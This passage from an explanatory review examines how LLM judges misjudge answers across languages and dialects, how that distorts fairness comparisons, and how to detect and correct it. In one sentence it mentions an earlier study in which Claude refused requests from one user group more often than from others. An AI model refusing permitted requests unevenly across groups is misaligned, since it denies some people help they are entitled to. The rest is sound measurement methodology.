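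Uncertainty doesn't seem to account for the whole effect. With total surprise controlled for, language still helped predict scores in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and question type. Surprise also didn't predict generosity within a single language. On chat questions, three of the four reward models tended to give more surprising answers lower scores. However, total surprise grows with answer length, so this last test may partly measure how the models react to long answers.

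### Choosing between two answers

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested pairwise judging with exam questions on 57 subjects. Professional translators had translated the questions into 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1, had to pick the better of two answers, one correct and one wrong.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges were most accurate in European languages, less accurate in Asian ones and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than chance. The amount of training text can't fully explain this, because the judges were more accurate in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, which Zhou and colleagues describe as higher-resource. They suggest that similarity to English may also matter.

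Low accuracy here means that the judge has trouble telling a correct Yoruba answer from a wrong one. It doesn't show that judges are harsh on African languages, because any bonus or penalty for Yoruba would apply to both answers and cancel out.

The drop from English was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a subject depends on culture and language. Working out what a tenant means by a question probably depends heavily on both, as psychology does, so judges of intent may show the larger drop, but nobody has tested this.

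In a second experiment, one answer was in English and the other in another language. The prompt told the judge to ignore the answers' language. The researchers measured favouritism by comparing the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct with its accuracy when the other answer was correct. If a judge was right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, it would have a 20-point preference for English.

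Most judges preferred the English answer when the question was in English, but they split when the question was in the other language. Aya Expanse almost always preferred English, M-Prometheus almost always preferred the other language, and some judges' preferences varied by language. Every judge except GPT-5.1 saw each pair in both orders, so position bias can't explain their preferences.

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether judges simply favour familiar text, an explanation researchers have proposed for self-preference. Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about -0.3 to -0.4. Language helped explain their choices even after accounting for perplexity, especially for Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

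It is uncertain exactly how much of the effect comes from familiarity and how much from language. To measure perplexity fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's usual style, but they couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. They acknowledge that errors in measuring perplexity would make it look less important than it is, and language more important.

### Judging correct answers in 25 languages

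*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) measured whether a judge gives the same verdict on the same answer in different languages. Five judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, assessed answers to five kinds of task, such as summarising a text or solving a mathematics problem. Every answer was the dataset's reference answer, so it should have passed in every language.

The paper measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, and treated each language as one rater. It reports an average of about 0.3, but its published results average 0.24 when the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect and 0.17 when they graded them from 1 to 5. Neither the larger models nor the one with special multilingual training was reliably more consistent.

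As in the Igbo study, kappa can be low even when most verdicts match. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers to questions about a passage and had a kappa of 0.14. These figures imply that it gave the same verdict in any two languages about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had almost the same kappa on translations, 0.15, but accepted only 54% of them, which implies agreement of about 58%, not far from the 50% expected from coin flips.

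Consistency with English was generally higher for European languages. Kappa between English and German or Spanish ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 on the passage questions. Kappa between English and Telugu was as low as 0.002 on mathematics.

All the answers in Fu and Liu's study were supposed to be correct, so a judge's mistakes could only make its scores too low. Zhou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that pointwise judges mark low-resource languages down. However, its main results show how often verdicts differ between languages, but not which languages get lower scores.

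### The language of the rubric

An evaluator who scores answers in several languages also has to choose a language for the rubric. Fu and Liu kept the instructions in English and told the judge which language the answer was in. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* translated the instructions along with everything else, so some of the half-point difference between languages could come from the translated prompt.

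Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tested both approaches. Four open-weight judges scored texts in 27 languages, 18 of which the study classes as low-resource African languages. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers. The table gives the change in the average score, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the researchers replaced an English rubric with one in the language of the answer:

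| Language | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | -0.91 | -0.58 |
| Swahili | -1.20 | +1.33 | -0.49 | -0.06 |
| Hausa | -1.56 | +1.19 | -0.19 | +0.07 |
| Yoruba | -2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | -0.02 |
| Average of 19 languages | -0.32 | +0.83 | -0.20 | -0.10 |

Several of these changes are larger than the half-point difference between Hindi and Italian. With Aya as the judge, translating the rubric would lower Yoruba scores by more than two points and slightly raise Spanish scores. An evaluator who translated the rubric to be fair to each group could create a large false gap between them.

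Part of the effect may have little to do with language. Gemma gave unusually low scores with the basic English prompt but scored close to the other judges with every other prompt, so its rise of 0.83 may come mostly from replacing a prompt that didn't suit it. Native speakers checked the translated prompts for only some of the languages, and a clumsy translation could have skewed a judge's scores. The mix of tasks also varied between languages, which makes comparisons down a column less reliable than comparisons across a row.

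Translating the rubric also changed how well the judges agreed with people, and no single choice was best for both judges. On machine translations involving African languages, Gemma's scores correlated at 0.46 with human ratings when the rubric was in the language of the translation and at 0.41 with one of the English prompts. For Aya, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.33.

Whether English or low-resource languages scored higher depended on the prompt. Averaged over the four judges, English scored 0.10 points higher with the basic English prompt and 0.13 points lower with a different English prompt. These averages are small partly because judges with opposite reactions offset each other, so an evaluator who uses only one judge could see a larger gap.

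### Why the studies disagree

The scoring format explains part of the disagreement, because it can reverse the apparent preference of a single judge. Two judges took part in both the pointwise study and the mixed-language one:

| Judge | Average score for English when judging one answer at a time | Preference when the question is in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | Lowest of 23 languages | Almost always the English answer |
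| M-Prometheus 14B | Fourth highest of 23 languages | Almost always the answer in the other language |

The two studies used different questions and partly different languages, so the comparison is loose. Their results are still compatible, because a judge may score a Hindi answer leniently on its own but prefer an English answer when the two appear side by side.

Whether a judge seems too harsh or too generous may depend as much on the quality of the answers as on the format. Suppose that good answers deserve 5 points and bad ones 2. A judge gives exactly these scores in English, but in a language it reads poorly, it distinguishes the answers less well and gives good ones 4 and bad ones 3. Researchers would find it a point too generous if they tested it only on bad answers, and a point too harsh if they tested it only on good ones. In a pairwise test, its accuracy would fall, because a small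 random error is more likely to reverse scores of 4 and 3 than scores of 5 and 2.

This is roughly how the studies differ. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* used rejected answers and found that scores were too generous, Fu and Liu used correct answers and so could find only scores that were too harsh, and Zhou and colleagues found lower pairwise accuracy. Some details of the first study also fit the explanation. Its reward models' scores varied most in English and least in Persian. On chat questions, one reward model's pairwise accuracy fell from 97% in English to 56% in Hebrew, and another's fell from 99% to 74%. But the explanation remains a hypothesis, because none of these studies reports average scores by language for both good and bad answers.

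If this is right, such a judge would pull a group's average towards the middle of the scale, much as errors in yes/no verdicts do. The judge would score a group too harshly if the system mostly understood its members, and too generously if the system mostly misunderstood them.

The choice of languages also makes the results harder to interpret. The strongest evidence of generosity comes from languages such as Hindi and Greek, which have a lot of text, though less than English. The worst pairwise accuracy comes from Swahili and Yoruba. A judge may behave differently when it understands most of a Greek answer than when it can barely follow a Yoruba one.

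### A hidden deficit and an invented one

Suppose tenants ask a chatbot about late fees in English and in Hindi. On a scale from 1 to 5, its understanding averages 4.0 for English speakers and 3.5 for Hindi speakers, because with Hindi speakers it sometimes misses that the landlord had overlooked late payments for months. The judge scores each answer on its own and tracks understanding correctly, except that it adds half a point to every Hindi answer. This is close to the average difference of 0.46 between Hindi and English in the pointwise study.

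| | English speakers | Hindi speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True understanding | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge's bonus | 0 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| Measured score | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The evaluator reports that the chatbot serves both groups equally well. This is the hidden gap from the general score equation, with a language offset instead of a length bonus. If the developer later fixed the problem, the Hindi speakers' measured average would rise to 4.5, and the chatbot would seem to understand them better than it understands the English speakers.

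Now suppose that a chatbot understands English and Swahili speakers equally well, and that the evaluator uses pairwise judging instead. For each of 100 matched requests, the judge compares the English and Swahili answers and picks the one that shows better understanding. The English answer is better in 20 pairs, the Swahili answer is better in 20, and the two are equally good in 60. The judge picks the better answer in all 40 unequal pairs, but in the 60 equal pairs it picks the English answer 45 times and the Swahili answer 15 times.

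The English answers therefore win 65 to 35, and the evaluator reports that the chatbot understands Swahili speakers less well. Showing the pairs in both orders wouldn't remove this false gap, because the preference depends on language, not position. Telling the judges to ignore language might not remove it either, since the judges in the mixed-language experiment were given that instruction.

### How often researchers check

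An evaluator could catch both mistakes by comparing the judge's scores with those of people who speak the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* found 33 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, that used LLM judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language.

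Some papers checked their judge only in the language where a check was least necessary. One paper built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers did not compare their judges with any reference, and three of those scored text in low-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage. Another had three models score answers in Yoruba, and no human reviewed the scores.

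Fifteen of the 33 papers used judges from only one model family, so their results couldn't show whether a different judge would be biased in the opposite direction. Human checks are most needed for low-resource languages, but they are also hardest to arrange there because few datasets contain human ratings in these languages. None of the papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

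## Can intent understanding be measured without a judge's opinion?

An evaluator who can't trust a judge, and can't find people to check it, can test whether a system's answers change with the wording of a request, compare them with an answer key, or check whether users got what they came for. The evaluator can also ask the users, who know best what they meant. None of these methods requires a judge's opinion, but each measures something slightly different from understanding.

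### Consistency across wordings

Kunievsky and Evans (ICML 2026) define understanding by behavior, so that a system understands intent if its responses stay the same when one intent is worded differently and change when the intent changes. Because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, the definition compares the full range of answers to each prompt and how often each occurs.

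Consistency across wordings and sensitivity to changes of intent are both necessary. A system that replies "It depends" to every request is perfectly consistent but may have understood none of them, while one that reacts to every change of intent may also react to every change of wording.

A system that has understood its users can still score badly under this definition. "It depends on your lease" may be the right answer for two tenants who want different things, but a system that gave it to both would appear to have confused their intents. This is less likely in the paper's main experiment, where the questions have numerical answers, such as how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of walking. Replacing "walking" with "running" changes the intent, so the number should change, but it should stay the same if the question is only rephrased.

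### Splitting up the variation

If an evaluator asks about several activities, words each question in several ways and sends each prompt many times, the numbers that come back will vary. Kunievsky and Evans divide their variance into three shares:

- Intent sensitivity (IS) is the share due to differences between the average answers to different intents.
- Articulation sensitivity (AS) is the share due to differences between the average answers to different wordings of the same intent.
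- Model uncertainty (MU) is the residual, the variation that remains when the system receives an identical prompt again.

> IS + AS + MU = 1

Two further measures summarise the result. The meaningful variability share (MVS) is the part of the explainable variation that comes from intent, and the Intent Comprehension Index is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS:

> MVS = IS / (IS + AS)
>
> index = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

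Two invented systems show how the index works:

| System | IS | AS | MU | MVS | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Y | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The two systems are equally unpredictable when given the same prompt twice. Y gets a lower index because more of its remaining variation comes from how people phrase the question.

IS is the harmonic mean of AS and MVS, so it is low if either of them is low. A system can't get a high IS just by ignoring the wording, because if it hardly reacts to anything, its AS will be small even if its MVS looks good.

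### Results for five models

For the main experiment, Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write 24 estimation questions in each of five areas, such as transport and personal finance. Each question had 12 intents and 10 wordings. Three Llama models and two Gemma models each answered every prompt about 25 times, giving about 1.77 million responses in total.

IS was about 20% for the two smallest models, Llama 3B and 8B, and about 50% for the three larger ones. The small models still had the higher MVS, because wording also had little effect on them. When the researchers asked Llama 3B how many bicycles cross a main bridge per hour, it gave much the same spread of numbers for mornings, evenings and weekends. Its IS on this question was 0.03 and its index was 0.06.

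Gemma 27B did badly for the opposite reason on a question about how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events. Every wording asked for the same number, but some produced answers of around 40 hours and others produced answers of 60 to 80 hours or well over 100. AS was 0.69 and the index was 0.18.

Some of this variation may come from rewordings that slightly changed the meaning. Two annotators checked 200 rewordings. One judged that 95% kept the original intent, and the other judged that 91% did. A larger limitation is that the models are older open-weight ones and the questions all ask for estimates, so the results are a poor guide to how a current chatbot handles a question about a lease.

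The average shares hardly changed when the researchers kept only 5 of the 25 responses to each prompt, so the number of responses needed is less of an obstacle than it seems. With few responses per prompt, chance differences between averages can look like sensitivity to wording, but the researchers' statistical model allows for this.

### Why the groups' wordings must be pooled

Kunievsky and Evans suggest that sensitivity to wording often correlates with dialect, accent or education, so a system with a high AS could disadvantage some groups. They did not test this, which would require collecting wordings from every user group and pooling them under each intent before calculating the shares.

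Suppose tenants ask, "I usually pay my rent late, and the late fee is $75. How much will I owe in fees this year?" Speakers of African American English write "I be paying my rent late" instead. The system multiplies the fee by 12 for the Standard English wordings, but it takes "I be paying" to mean that the tenant is late this month only. Four intents, each with a different fee, produce these answers every time:

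| Late fee | Answer to Standard English wordings | Answer to African American English wordings |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $300 | $25 |
| $50 | $600 | $50 |
| $75 | $900 | $75 |
| $100 | $1,200 | $100 |

Within each group, the answer changes with the fee but never with the wording, so IS is 1, AS is 0 and the index is a perfect 1. An evaluator who calculated the index separately for each group would report that the system understands both equally well, even though it misreads every request from one of them.

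If the evaluator pools the same number of wordings from each group under each intent, the answers no longer agree. A tenant with a $75 fee gets the answer $900 or $75, depending on dialect. IS and the index both fall to 0.19, and AS rises to 0.81.

AS can be divided further into differences between the two groups' average answers and differences between wordings within a group. In this example, all of it comes from differences between the groups. In real data, an evaluator should also compare the residual for each group, because a dialect might make the system less certain rather than consistently wrong. If the system guessed at the meaning of "I be paying" each time, much of the dialect's effect would appear in MU.

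The pooled index still doesn't show which group the system misread. It would be the same if $75 were the right answer and the Standard English speakers got the wrong one. The index also depends on the intents the evaluator chooses, since a wider range of fees would change how much of the variation comes from intent. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if both systems received the same set of requests.

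### How a judge's bias can return

Numerical answers are useful for comparing user groups because once a program has reduced an answer to "900", its length, tone and formatting can't affect the result. Kunievsky and Evans used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the numbers, and two annotators accepted 94% and 91% of 200 extractions. A language model is still involved, but finding a number depends much less on taste than rating an answer does.

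Most requests don't have numerical answers, so the evaluator has to turn free text into something measurable. Kunievsky and Evans list several ways to do this, including a score from an evaluator model, but using such a score would bring back the judge's biases. If a judge takes 0.3 points off answers to speakers of African American English, the scores will differ between wordings of the same intent, and the calculation will count that difference as the system's sensitivity to wording.

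Another option is to represent each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that a model derives from the text, and measure its distance from the embedding of an ideal answer. This doesn't require a judge, but embeddings can reflect style as well as meaning. Where the request allows it, making the system choose from fixed categories is safer. For the late-fee question, the categories might be "yes", "no" and "depends on the lease". In a smaller experiment, the researchers had models approve or reject loan applications and used a version of the calculation designed for categories.

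A model's opinion can also affect the test before any system has answered. GPT-4.1 decided whether each rewording had the same meaning as the original and discarded those it judged different. If such a filter misread the habitual "be", it would discard the wordings that the evaluator most needs to test. Speakers of the dialect should decide whether a rewording keeps the original meaning.

The method can also miss refusals. The researchers discarded responses with no definite number and asked again, which is reasonable for studying estimates. But in a comparison of user groups, this would hide whether a system refuses one group more often, as Claude did in the 2024 study with user biographies.

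### Answer keys

An answer key can show which group the system misread. If the correct answer in the key is $900, the system's answer of $75 is wrong, and no judge has to decide how well the system understood the tenant.

The drawback is that a key measures ability as well as understanding, and a system can also misread a question and choose the right option by luck. Asking the same questions in two dialects removes part of this problem, because both versions require the same knowledge. But ability still affects the size of the gap. If misread questions are as hard as the others, then:

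> drop in accuracy = share misread × (accuracy when understood − accuracy when misread)

Suppose two systems each misread 10% of questions in a dialect and none in Standard English. If the questions have four options, a system that misreads one still has about a 25% chance of guessing the right answer. A strong system that gets 85% right when it understands the question will score 6 percentage points lower in the dialect than in Standard English. A weak one that gets 35% right will score only 1 point lower, although it misreads just as many questions.

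*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* tested three small or older models on three sets of questions that software had rewritten in six dialects of English. The answer options stayed in Standard American English. Most drops in accuracy were a few percentage points or less. GPT-4o mini got 71.5% of MMLU's general-knowledge questions right in Standard American English and 69.2% in African American English. On yes/no questions from Google searches, its accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.8%.

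Even these figures are not exact comparisons, because the study left out questions that the rewriting rules didn't change, so each dialect has a different set. GPT-4o mini's lowest MMLU score was 65.4%, in Chicano English, but that score covers only 6,772 questions, compared with 11,672 in Standard American English. The questions in the smaller set may have been harder. On questions that the model had answered correctly in Standard American English, its accuracy fell less in Chicano English than in any other dialect.

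The paper's largest drop, 21.6 percentage points, also comes from questions that the model, Gemma 2B, had first answered correctly in Standard American English. Accuracy on such questions starts at 100%, so it can only stay the same or fall. Gemma 2B's overall MMLU score was 34.1% in both Standard American and Singaporean English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost when the dialect changed. With accuracy this close to guessing, many answers would probably have changed even if the dialect hadn't.

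*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) showed this problem by running the check in both directions. It compared Cairene, the prestigious Arabic dialect of Cairo, with Sa'idi, a less prestigious Egyptian dialect, by changing one grammatical feature at a time. Of the questions on one benchmark that the small model NileChat-4B answered correctly in Cairene, it got 29.6% wrong in Sa'idi. In the other direction, the figure was 27.9%. The model's overall accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between the two dialects.

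Looking only at the questions answered correctly in Cairene would have made an unstable model seem heavily biased. McNemar's test, which both studies use, avoids this by comparing how many answers became wrong with how many became right. The test showed that another small model, Jais-2-8B, did significantly worse in Sa'idi on most of the benchmarks, so the gap was sometimes real.

Answer keys can also help locate a misunderstanding. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases* applied grammatical rules one at a time and identified three that were particularly harmful to accuracy. The first uses existential "it", as in "It's a fee on my account" for "There's a fee on my account", the second drops a form of "be" before a noun, and the third replaces "you" with "y'all". Where each rule applied, it accounted for at least 45% of the drop in accuracy caused by the full set of dialect rules. A developer could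 use this result to choose training examples, but could not do the same with a judge's average score.

### Damaged and over-helpful rewrites

The quality of the matched prompts limits any comparison based on an answer key. Newer and stronger models also seem sensitive to changes in wording, but the evidence depends heavily on automatic rewriting. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions to resemble the English of beginners from eight first-language backgrounds. GPT-5.2's accuracy on MMLU fell from 85.7% to between 69% and 74%, depending on the first language.

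This could be a large gap in understanding, or the rewriting could have removed information that the questions needed. A result on mathematics problems makes the second explanation plausible. Severe typing errors lowered the strongest models' scores by about 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' scores by 18 to 19, which fits with stronger models being better at working out what a messy sentence means. Rewriting the problems in beginners' English lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts, 19 to 22 points. Even a strong model can't recover a number or condition that the rewriting removed. Checking whether fluent English speakers can still answer the rewritten questions would help show which explanation is right.

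Machine-made versions can also hide a gap between languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same questions in English, in human translations and in translations by a language model. On a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 94.1% in the human translations and 97.7% in the machine translations. The gap with English was therefore 4.7 points for the human translations and 1.1 for the machine ones. The paper suggests that the machine translations stay closer to the English and are easier for models to read than the human ones.

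The same may be true of dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases* cites Lin and colleagues (2025), who found larger drops on African American English texts written by people than on rule-based ones. Most evaluations of such biases use synthetic, stylised or decontextualised text, as De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), so they used 100 segments of recorded conversation. But ordinary conversation has no answer key, so an evaluator who wants both realism and a key has to ask speakers to word the questions themselves.

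### Tasks with a checkable outcome

Researchers can also give real users a goal and check whether the system achieves it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people act as customers of an online shop and chat with an assistant based on GPT-4o. The researchers told participants what to request, such as a change to an order, and the participants used their own words. A program marked a task as successful if the shop's database ended up in the correct state and the assistant's replies contained all the required information.

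The assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the difference was about 19 percentage points, but only 22 of them spoke African American English.

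This gap can't come from a judge's taste, so it is some of the strongest evidence that a system served one group worse. It is weaker evidence that the system understood that group less well, because a task can fail even if the assistant understood every message. The assistant may have used the database incorrectly, or the customer may have forgotten part of the instructions. The two groups also differed in race as well as dialect, and each participant worded their own requests, so dialect alone may not explain the result. Reading the failed conversations with help from speakers of the dialect could separate these causes.

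Replacing the participants with simulated users would be cheaper but less reliable. Across levels of task difficulty, success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real people by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English.

Answer keys and outcome checks both assume that a request has one correct interpretation. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) scores answers to ambiguous questions in two ways, against one randomly chosen intent or against any plausible intent. The paper notes that scoring against a single intent may be unfair when the user has no chance to reply, because a real user could see that the answer addressed another question and clarify. Accepting any plausible intent is too lenient, because users don't benefit from a good answer to a question they didn't mean. If one group's requests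 leave more unstated, the choice of method will change the measured gap between groups.

### Asking the users

The person who wrote a request can resolve ambiguities in it that nobody else can. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which trains safety classifiers to take intent into account, an LLM judge and two people rated how well 100 machine-written statements of intent matched human-written ones. The judge gave the same rating as a domain expert on 64% of them and the same rating as the second person on 51%, so the two people disagreed with each other on at least 13. Asking more outsiders would not necessarily reveal what the prompt's writer wanted.

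One way to measure understanding is to have the system restate the request before answering it, and ask the user whether the restatement is correct. For example, it might ask a tenant, "Do you want to know whether your landlord can start charging a late fee after accepting late rent for months?" The tenant can answer yes or no without knowing the law, so this separates understanding from legal knowledge. It also makes a pleasant answer less likely to influence the verdict. However, restating a request might make the system read it more carefully than usual, so the result could overstate how well it understands ordinary messages.

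Asking users after they have seen the answer avoids that problem but relies on them to notice a misreading. The tenant who asked about a year of fees might accept "$75" without realising that the system counted only one month. Another might be so pleased with clear steps for paying on time that she forgets she asked about the landlord's rights. Researchers don't seem to have measured how often this happens. An evaluator could estimate it by including some answers that deliberately misread the question and counting how many the users catch.

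Errors in users' verdicts can also differ between groups. One group may be more reluctant to complain, or less familiar with the subject and so less likely to spot a wrong answer. One group may also rate more harshly. The study by Fleisig and colleagues did not rule this out for its native speakers' comprehension ratings. Having everyone also rate the same few conversations would show whether one group is generally stricter, although a conversation in one dialect may be harder for the other group to follow.

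## How can a gap caused by the judge be detected and corrected?

An evaluator can find out how much of a measured gap comes from the judge by giving it requests and answers that differ in only one known way. Correcting the scores for the judge's bias is harder because it usually requires human labels for requests from every group.

### A crossed test

To test a judge on the late-fee question, an evaluator could write four answers. Two address whether the landlord can charge the fee, one curtly and the other in polished prose with the same content. The other two miss the question and give steps for paying on time, again in a curt and a polished version. The judge scores every answer twice, once with the Standard English request and once with the African American English one. The evaluator repeats this with many matched requests and averages the scores. An invented judge that scores from 1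 to 10 might produce these averages:

| Answer | Standard English request | African American English request | Effect of dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the fee, curt | 7.6 | 6.6 | -1.0 |
| Addresses the fee, polished | 8.4 | 7.4 | -1.0 |
| Misses the question, curt | 2.6 | 3.2 | +0.6 |
| Misses the question, polished | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.6 |

The answer is the same across each row, so the difference between the two scores shows how the wording of the request affects the judge's score. Comparing a curt answer with its polished version in the same column shows the effect of style. Here, polish adds 0.8 points for both wordings.

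When the request is in African American English, this judge takes a point off good answers but adds 0.6 points to bad ones, as it might if it often couldn't tell what the tenant was asking. The average effect of dialect over the four answers is only -0.2 points, but the false gap between groups depends on how often the system understands requests. If a system gave curt answers and understood 90% of the requests from each group, the judge would report a false gap of 0.84 points. If the system understood only 40%, the false gap would be 0.04 points. The only way to predict this is to test the judge on both good and bad answers.

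Speakers of the dialect need to confirm that the two requests mean the same thing, and the answers shouldn't quote the request or imitate its dialect. The evaluator should also send some prompts twice, as Lukassen and colleagues did, to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

### Showing the judge the intent

The crossed test uses answers that the evaluator wrote, but the gap to be explained is in the scores of the system's own answers. The evaluator can have the judge score those answers again, with a plain statement of the user's intent in place of the request. For both tenants, the statement could be "The tenant wants to know whether a landlord who has accepted late rent for months can start charging a late fee." A speaker of the dialect should write or check it.

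In the earlier false-gap example, the judge put Standard English speakers 0.7 points ahead. Of that gap, 0.3 points arose because the judge misread African American English, and 0.4 because the answers Standard English speakers received were longer. Replacing every request with a statement of intent would reduce the gap to 0.4 points. The evaluator could then test whether length explains the rest by changing only the length of some answers.

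The evaluator could also run another round of scoring in which the judge sees the statement and the original request together. If scores for the dialect speakers are still lower than with the statement alone, the judge is probably not misreading the request, because it also has the statement of what the tenant meant. It may be reacting to the dialect itself, and the evaluator would do better to leave the original request out. The statement then has to include any preference the user expressed about the answer, such as wanting it in one line, or the judge can't check whether the system followed that preference.

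### Style cues on better and worse answers

Tests that put a style cue only on worse answers can hide a bias, as some of CALM's did. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built three more such tests with 500 pairs each. They added invented citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting to wrong answers, and left the correct answers plain or made them sound hesitant. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score on the citation test.

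This makes the improvements they report hard to interpret. When their prompt included a warning about appeals to authority, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 26B on the citation test rose from 51.0% to 74.8%. Gemma may have become better at ignoring citations, or it may have started to penalise all of them. In a comparison of user groups, a judge that penalises all citations would mark a system down for giving one group more sources.

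Soumik avoided this problem for length by testing both padded and truncated answers. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass only the truncation test, and one that always preferred the shorter answer would pass neither. The crossed test does the same for polish by polishing both answers that address the fee and answers that miss the question.

### Separating the judge's severity from the answers

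With scores from several judges on several criteria, a statistical model can estimate how harsh each judge is towards each group. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sachdeva and Boudol applied to ratings of hate speech, describes how likely a rater is to give a score of k rather than the score just below it. For a judge of intent understanding, it would be:

> log-odds of k over k − 1 = understanding − difficulty of the criterion − judge's severity − barrier to score k − extra severity for the group

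The last term represents differential rater functioning. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. An extra severity of 0.5 toward one group would multiply the odds of the 4 by 0.61, so the judge would choose it over the 3 38% of the time.

Evaluators can also use the model to check whether a rating scale works as intended. On a question about violence, the nine LLMs that Sachdeva and Boudol tested agreed with each other fairly well (0.758, where 1 is perfect), but some higher scores had a lower barrier than the scores below them. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a usable scale, and evaluators who find this pattern may need to merge neighbouring scores.

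If one group's scores are low, the system may have understood that group less well, or the judge may have been stricter with it. The model can't separate these explanations without a point of reference. Sachdeva and Boudol supplied one by fixing the hatefulness of each comment at a value estimated from human ratings. An evaluator could fix the quality of each of the system's answers in the same way, or use the crossed test, in which the same answer appears with both requests.

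Other LLM judges make a poor reference because they may have the same bias. All nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the human ratings predicted, so comparing the LLMs only with each other would have missed much of this bias. Sachdeva and Boudol propose using the model for LLM judges but tested it only on people's ratings of text.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a related model to seven LLM judges. Item response theory, which test designers use to check exam questions, treats a score as a noisy sign of an underlying quality. Their version is:

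> P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (quality − threshold for k)))

Discrimination is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. Choi and colleagues made trivial changes to the scoring prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They then estimated discrimination and thresholds separately for each version of the prompt, treating the quality of the answers as fixed.

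An evaluator could use the same design with dialects in place of typing errors. Suppose the threshold for a pass is 0, and the judge's discrimination is 2 for requests in Standard English and 1 for requests in African American English. An answer one unit above the threshold passes 88% of the time when the request is in Standard English and 73% when it is in African American English, while an answer one unit below passes 12% and 27% of the time. This is the pattern in the crossed test, where good answers lose points and bad ones gain them. The Rasch model would describe it less well because it assumes the same discrimination for all requests.

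Choi and colleagues recommend checking that a judge is consistent before comparing it with people. They ask, for example, that at least 70% of the variation in its estimated quality scores reflect real differences between answers. A judge could meet this standard and still be biased against a dialect, since it may misread "I be paying" in the same way every time.

### Correcting yes/no verdicts

Once an evaluator knows how often a judge is wrong, simple arithmetic can correct its verdicts. Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It reverses the earlier equation that turned a true rate into a measured one:

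> true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of the answers that the judge has also labelled. In a comparison of user groups, each group needs its own estimates. For example, in the false-gap case from the earlier table of yes/no verdicts, the judge's specificity was 0.80 for each group, but its sensitivity was 0.95 for group A and 0.85 for group B. Pooling the groups gives a specificity of 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.90, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

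| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Measured rate | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 85.7% | 74.3% | 11.4 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The pooled correction makes the false gap worse. It divides the measured gap of 8 points by 0.90 + 0.80 − 1, or 0.70, which widens it to about 11.4 points. This adjustment is right when a judge makes mistakes at the same rates for both groups, because such a judge shrinks true gaps. Here the gap came from a difference in error rates between the groups, which the pooled correction ignores because it applies the same average rates to both.

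Pooling also misses most of a hidden gap. In the earlier hidden-gap case, the judge reported 80% and 78.5% when the true rates were 80% and 70%. Correcting these figures with pooled error rates would give about 76% and 74%, a gap of 2.4 points instead of the true 10.

The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the labelled sample as for the rest of the data. If people label mostly short answers and the judge makes more mistakes on long ones, the correction will be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers and combining the corrected results. They also extend the method to rating scales, but a six-point scale requires many more labels because there are 30 separate error rates to estimate for each group.

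### How much 100 labels can show

Estimates from a small human-labelled sample are imprecise, and the correction magnifies their errors. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

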